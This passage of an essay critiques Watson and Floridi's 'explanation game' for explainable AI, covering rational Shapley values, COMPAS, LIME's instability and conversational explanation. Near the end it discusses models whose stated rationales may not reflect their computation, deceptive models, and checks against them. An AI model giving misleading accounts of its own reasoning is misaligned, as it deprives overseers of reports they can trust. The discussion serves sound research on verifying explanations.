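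In a test on COMPAS, the model that predicts reoffending, Watson used a random forest trained on ProPublica's data to imitate it. Watson compared the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% of whom were African American (against 60% in the whole dataset), with 356 defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions to race was significantly larger with this comparison group than with the whole dataset (t = 3.874, p < 0.001). The model was the same both times, so the larger gap reflects the change of comparison group, not extra bias in the model.

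Watson then considers a 21-year-old Black defendant who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The defendant has the same utilities and starting probabilities as Alice in the bank example. Ordinary and rational Shapley values both lead the defendant to sue, and Watson prefers the rational ones because they give a higher expected reward. But this defendant, like Alice, would have sued without any explanation, so the higher reward reflects only greater confidence in the same choice.

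In another example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data and are both at high risk of their diabetes getting worse. Bert does not want to give up carbohydrates, and Ernie does not want to give up fat. Bert's rational Shapley values are higher for body mass index (94.9) than for blood pressure (29.2), which Watson takes to favour a low-fat diet. Ernie's are higher for blood pressure (66.9) than for body mass index (42.6), which favours a low-carbohydrate diet.

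This shows that preferences can change which explanation the method returns, but not that the new explanation helps anyone decide. Bert values a low-fat diet at 5 if his predicted risk falls below the high-risk level and −1 if it doesn't. He values a low-carbohydrate diet at 1 and −6 in the same two cases, so he is better off with the low-fat diet either way. Ernie's values are the reverse. An explanation could change either man's choice only by showing that the diet he likes less is much more likely to work, but Watson's formula uses the same probabilities for both diets. Watson made up the utilities in all the examples, and none of the examples tests the explanations on real users.

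Watson considers the objection that the method encourages confirmation bias, since users could keep trying comparison groups until one supported what they wanted to believe. Watson replies that the search will sometimes fail because no cases fit the user's description, and that a group with only a few cases will give unstable results, which a proper statistical test should reject. People will also disagree about the right group, so Watson says they should state which one they used.

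The first two replies deal with groups that are empty or very small. They don't help when a user can choose among several large groups. The user's bias is only part of that problem, because the program itself picks the group with the most encouraging result. Openness is a better safeguard, especially if the other side in a dispute can repeat the analysis with a different group, but it relies on someone else to check the explanation.

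Watson also offers a proof that rational Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy both Shapley's original conditions and a new one, rationality. An explanation is rational if no other comparison group would give the user a higher expected reward. Watson supposes that some other group gives a higher reward than a "relevant" one, and infers that the relevant group must have been wrongly specified. But Watson defines a relevant group by its outcomes and by how its inputs may vary, without mentioning rewards. Two groups could both fit this definition and give different rewards, so Watson assumes the link between relevance and reward that the proof needs to establish.

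### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation can't improve the choices of an ideal agent who already has the model's inputs and prediction and knows how these relate to the truth. The explanation is calculated from the inputs and the prediction, so it adds no information. The result does not apply directly to Alice, who doesn't know how the model behaves. But it does mean that explanations help people with such decisions only because people are not ideal agents, and experiments are needed to measure how much they help.

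Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have depended little on what the explanations contained. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. Guo and colleagues say this is unsurprising because those explanations offered little information that people had not already used.

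Both analyses measure usefulness by accuracy and treat every participant as having the same goal. They test whether explanations help people with a task, but not whether tailoring them to individual preferences helps. Testing that would require giving ordinary and tailored explanations to people with different things at stake and comparing how well their decisions turned out.

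## Is an explanation a conversation, and does that make it subjective?

In the explanation game, Alice learns by asking Bob questions, but Watson and Floridi say little about why explaining should take this form. Watson gave a philosophical defence later, in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022). Most methods compute an explanation once and deliver it as a finished product, such as a heatmap or a list of important inputs. Watson argues that explaining is better understood as a process in which at least two parties ask and answer questions until one of them understands.

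### Why a conversation?

Many twentieth-century philosophers treated an explanation as an argument or model with certain features. Carl Hempel, for example, thought that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and prior conditions. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1980 that such accounts leave out the person asking. He argued that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that what the person is asking for depends on the context.

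Watson illustrates this with a patient, Jack. A model has diagnosed him with a rare disease, although he has no outward symptoms. His doctor, Jill, may want an explanation in terms of gene activity and cells, because she hopes to spot the disease earlier in other patients. Jack may prefer one in terms of familiar bodily functions, because he hopes to treat his condition by changing his habits.

Van Fraassen's argument shows that an explanation must suit its context, but not that it must be a conversation. Jack could fill in a form about his background and aims, and software could then write a single explanation for him. Watson answers that any explanation may confuse Jack or raise a question he had not foreseen, so the form might not cover everything he needs to ask. Douglas Walton's model of explanation as dialogue allows for this, because each party can ask about whatever seems unclear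 or odd.

The game is only partly like a conversation. Bob trains his explanation model, *g*, before Alice asks her first question about it, so she can ask what *g* predicts but can't change it. If she wants to know about something that *g* leaves out, Bob has to build another model.

Watson claims two advantages for conversation: it adapts to each person, and it promotes trust. Watson supports both mostly by analogy, noting that children follow one "why" with another and that a naturalist's question about finches' beaks can lead to a theory of evolution. Watson cites no study that compares conversations with static explanations. Several research groups had built interactive systems, but Watson notes that none was yet popular and that one needed a hand-made map of concepts for every application. Earlier reviews had already recognised that explanation is a process as well as a product, according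 to *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021).

Users can trust a model that does not deserve it because of how it is explained. Watson cites an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues manipulated explanations so that a discriminatory text-processing model looked fair to users. A conversation would give users more chances to find such a fault, but a dishonest explainer could also use it to reassure them.

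### Does anything go?

Watson and Floridi hold that a good explanation depends on who is asking, but they deny that "anything goes", because once Alice has specified her inputs, nobody's opinion changes the scores. The right dose of a medicine is similarly objective, even though it depends on the patient's weight. Some may still object that if explanations depend on the person asking, there is no fact about which of two is better. Watson and Floridi trace this objection to the view that every fact has exactly one true explanation. They reply that even if such an explanation existed, it would often be useless, like the full formula of a neural network.

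This is a good answer to the charge of relativism. But Watson and Floridi go further and say that at any level of abstraction there is "a unique ordering of explanations". Each score gives an ordering, but the three scores together usually don't. Explanations A, B and D of the misread digit were equally relevant, and none of them dominated another. To rank them, Alice has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with simplicity. The table adds up their two error scores under three sets of weights, and lower totals are better.

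| Explanation | Equal weights | Simplicity counts double | Accuracy counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

B comes first with equal weights, D when simplicity counts double, and A when accuracy counts five times.

Watson and Floridi say they give all three criteria equal weight and that other weights would be easy to add. But equal weight has no clear meaning when one of the scores is a utility. Explanation C had errors of 0.10 and 0.20 and an irrelevance of −1, for a total of −0.70. A's total was −1.65, which is lower and therefore better. If Alice divided all her utilities by 100, she would make the same choices, but A's total would become 0.33 and C's 0.29, so C would now be better.

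Explanations at different levels of abstraction are even harder to compare, and Watson and Floridi accept that such explanations may be incommensurable. Suppose Alice makes mistakes on 10% of questions about strokes and 10% of questions about pixels. Her error rates are equal, but they measure her success at different tasks. She can still compare how useful the two explanations are if her possible actions and causes stay the same.

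The players can therefore defend the more modest claim that some explanations are worse than others whatever positive weights Alice chooses, as C is worse than B, while the ranking of the rest depends on her priorities. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) similarly say that people weigh the aspects of interpretability differently, but that whether an explanation has dealt properly with a particular aspect is a matter of objective fact.

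### Faithful to the model or to the world?

Watson's 2022 paper raises two other problems for interpretable machine learning, and both affect the explanation game. First, researchers want explanations to be faithful without saying what they should be faithful to. Suppose the model would not have diagnosed Jack if his heart rate had been lower. An explanation based on this fact is faithful to the model, but it may not be faithful to the disease. Heart rate might only be a sign of a hidden biological mechanism, or it might be so closely tied to another measurement that no real patient could have Jack's other results with a lower heart rate.

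Watson uses this distinction to settle a dispute about how to measure an input's importance. Marginal measures vary one input without regard to the others, while conditional measures test whether an input provides information about the outcome that the other inputs do not. Critics of marginal measures, such as Hooker and Mentch, point out that shuffling the pregnancy data in a medical dataset produces pregnant men. The model may predict badly for these impossible patients, which makes pregnancy look important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome.

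Watson argues that marginal and conditional measures are both correct, but for different purposes. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs a marginal measure, because he is asking what the model does. If Jill trusts the model and wants to learn about the disease, she needs a conditional one.

A conditional measure cannot identify causes by itself. Watson describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because doctors had sent such patients straight to intensive care. If the data did not record who went to intensive care, a conditional measure would still link asthma to survival. Watson therefore says that researchers who want to learn about the world also need a causal model of it.

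The game scores an explanation's accuracy against the model, not against the world. That suits an audit, but it is a problem for Jack, who has to decide whether to accept an aggressive and possibly dangerous treatment. The value of that choice depends on whether he has the disease, so his relevance score depends on facts about his body that the accuracy score doesn't measure. Bob could explain the model perfectly and still give Jack little reason to change his mind about the treatment. To help him, Bob would also need evidence about how well the basis for the model's prediction matches the biology.

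### How sure can Alice be?

Finally, Watson complains that popular methods rarely report how likely their explanations are to be wrong. Watson draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who argues that there is evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false.

LIME's straight-line approximations show why this matters. Suppose an invented model has one input, *x*, and the output *x*³ − *x*, and LIME fits a straight line to evenly spaced cases around *x* = 0. If the cases run from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope is about −0.99, so raising *x* seems to lower the output. If they run from −2 to 2, the slope is 1.4, and raising *x* seems to increase it. If they run from about −1.29 to 1.29, the slope is zero, and *x* seems not to matter. Someone who sees only one of these lines can't tell that the answer depends on the range of cases. Watson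 suggests reporting standard errors and, more usefully, showing how the weights change as the range widens.

Watson and Floridi had already done part of this by requiring Bob to tell Alice how often *g* is wrong. But an average error rate does not test a particular claim. In the bad bank example, the wealth explanation was as accurate as the race explanation, although it wrongly suggested that race made no difference. A severe test of that suggestion is to change only Alice's race and run the model again. This takes almost no effort, and it would have shown that race affected the bank's decision.

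The players also measure their scores on samples. If *g* is wrong in 500 of 5,000 test cases, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 9% to 11%. Bob can easily run that many queries. But Alice might answer only 50 questions about *g* before she gets tired. If she gets five wrong, her measured error is also 10%, but the interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Simplicity depends most on a human, so it is likely to be the least certain score.

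### Rival accounts of explanation

Some philosophers doubt that neural networks need a new theory of explanation. In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), which PhilArchive lists as citing *The Explanation Game*, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that existing theories already apply to these networks. According to Beisbart and Räz, the three hold that a network's output has a causal explanation like any other, but that the explanation may be too complex to understand. Interpretation makes it more understandable by relating it to a second explanation.

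The game is compatible with much of this. Watson and Floridi accept that a network's full formula meets Woodward's conditions for an explanation, and Bob's simpler model could serve as the second explanation. Beisbart and Räz are less convinced by the distinction. They say computer scientists usually have no explanation to start from and want to understand the model itself.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez also disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues, arguing that their chosen theories do not apply to deep neural networks as they would to natural phenomena. Páez calls instead for "understandable AI". Beisbart and Räz link Páez's earlier work to the idea that the goal is a broad understanding of a model, which may include answers to many kinds of question. Watson and Floridi largely take for granted that explanation and understanding go together, but their simplicity score does measure one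 part of understanding, Alice's ability to predict *g*.

Beisbart and Räz describe the game as having a narrower aim than rival frameworks, since it looks for the best explanation of a single outcome. They also discuss a dilemma for the whole field: an explanation of a deep network seems bound to be either too complicated to use or partly false. One solution they consider is to use a simplified model while remembering where it goes wrong. The game helps Alice somewhat with this because Bob reports the average error of *g*, but she can't tell from an average which of its answers are false.

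Buijsman (2022) makes the most direct criticism in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, which also starts from Woodward's theory. Buijsman objects that Watson and Floridi consider only local explanations of a single model, and that their formal framework does not show how Woodward's definition bears on existing methods. The first point is partly unfair, because Bob can explain *f* everywhere by leaving out the kernel. But Bob can't get credit for a rule that also holds for other models, and Buijsman thinks such a rule explains more.

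Buijsman calls an explanation deeper if it is more accurate, has a broader scope or uses more abstract variables. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the light was red" is better than "it pecked because the light was scarlet", because it also covers other shades of red. These criteria offer a way to compare explanations at different levels of abstraction, which the explanation game lacks. But more abstraction is not always better. Buijsman discusses Franklin-Hall's objection that "it pecked because something stimulated it" can be even more abstract and yet explain less. This happens if "stimulated" covers red lights, food and a tickle on the chin.

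Buijsman also insists that an explanation must contain a general rule, and cites experiments that raise a practical problem for the game. In one, by van der Waa and colleagues, people who were given two examples with each of a system's decisions were no better at identifying the deciding factor, or at predicting the system's decisions, than people who received no explanation. Those who received a rule were better at identifying the factor, though not at predicting. Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw a series of Shapley explanations tended to generalise from them incorrectly. Alice also has to build a general model from answers about particular changes. She might learn faster if Bob showed her the rule and let her ask about it afterwards.

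### When the model can talk

A language model usually picks its words by random sampling, so it lacks the precision that the game assumes. Bob can't average a hundred paragraphs as he would a hundred numbers, but he can measure how often the answers have a given property, such as being a refusal. If the model refuses in 70 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 60% and 79%. Bob would need about 8,000 runs to estimate it to within one percentage point, and he would have to repeat them for every change to the prompt that Alice asks about.

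Language models can also play Bob. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that lets users upload a model and ask about it in ordinary language. A language model rephrases each question, a router sends it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the assistant explains the result. As in the game, the explainer is separate from the model it explains.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help people understand the model itself. They call this agentic interpretability. Over many turns, the model infers what the user knows and adapts its teaching, while the user learns how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues do not cite Watson and Floridi, but their cooperative teacher closely resembles Bob. Their approach would save Alice some work, because the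 model would infer what she knows from the conversation instead of asking her to specify it in advance.

One test they suggest is whether the user can predict the model's behaviour on new examples. This would measure Alice's error about *f* directly, which none of the game's scores does. However, the paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples, such as a chess program that teaches a player new concepts through puzzles, and it reports no experiment on whether such conversations work.

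A model's explanation of its own behavior may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues say that models do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to teach the grammar. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise warns that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced an answer. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, published in *Minds and Machines*, recommends treating the outputs of explanation methods as causal claims. It argues that presenting them as a decision-maker's reasons may lead people to rely on them too much.

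As in the game, Bob can treat such rationales as candidate explanations and check them against the model. Suppose a model refuses a request, and its stated reason is that the request mentioned a knife. Bob can remove the knife and run the new prompt 100 times. If the model refused the original prompt 95 times out of 100 and still refuses 95 times, the knife probably made little difference. If it now refuses only five times, the result supports the stated reason, which the test could easily have contradicted.

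This also answers a worry raised by Durán and Jongsma, who argue that an explanation tool can't justify trust in a black box unless someone first shows that the tool is transparent, which raises the same problem again, without end. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sees no such regress, because a tool can correctly describe part of a model's behaviour without making the whole model transparent. Likewise, Alice doesn't need to know how Bob arrives at his explanations if she can check them.

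Such checks have limits when a model is trying to mislead. Watson and Floridi wrote that deliberate deception was "not (yet)" one of the harms that algorithms posed. Kim and colleagues take the possibility seriously, and say that methods that examine a model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of a network while asking the model to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it did not control.

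Conversation also makes explanations harder to compare. Two people who ask different follow-up questions may come away with different accounts of the same model, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* notes that this makes results difficult to reproduce. Kim and colleagues propose that the model should write a summary at the end, which other people could check. This summary is a finished product of the kind Watson criticised, but a court or a second doctor needs an explanation that stays the same for every reader, even though a conversation may be the best way for Jack to understand his diagnosis.

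Another weakness of the game is its assumption that Bob is on Alice's side. Watson and Floridi propose, but do not build, a variant that would address this by having Carol compete with Bob. In the bad bank example, Bob might speak for the bank and blame Alice's wealth, while Carol, working for a civil rights group, might point to Alice's race. Alice would then hear both explanations.

But Alice would need a good way to choose, because if she relied on the relevance score, Carol could win by exaggerating. Alice would do better to test each claim on the model, or to let Bob and Carol test each other's claims. Even then, competition would not reveal a fact that both of them wanted to hide.
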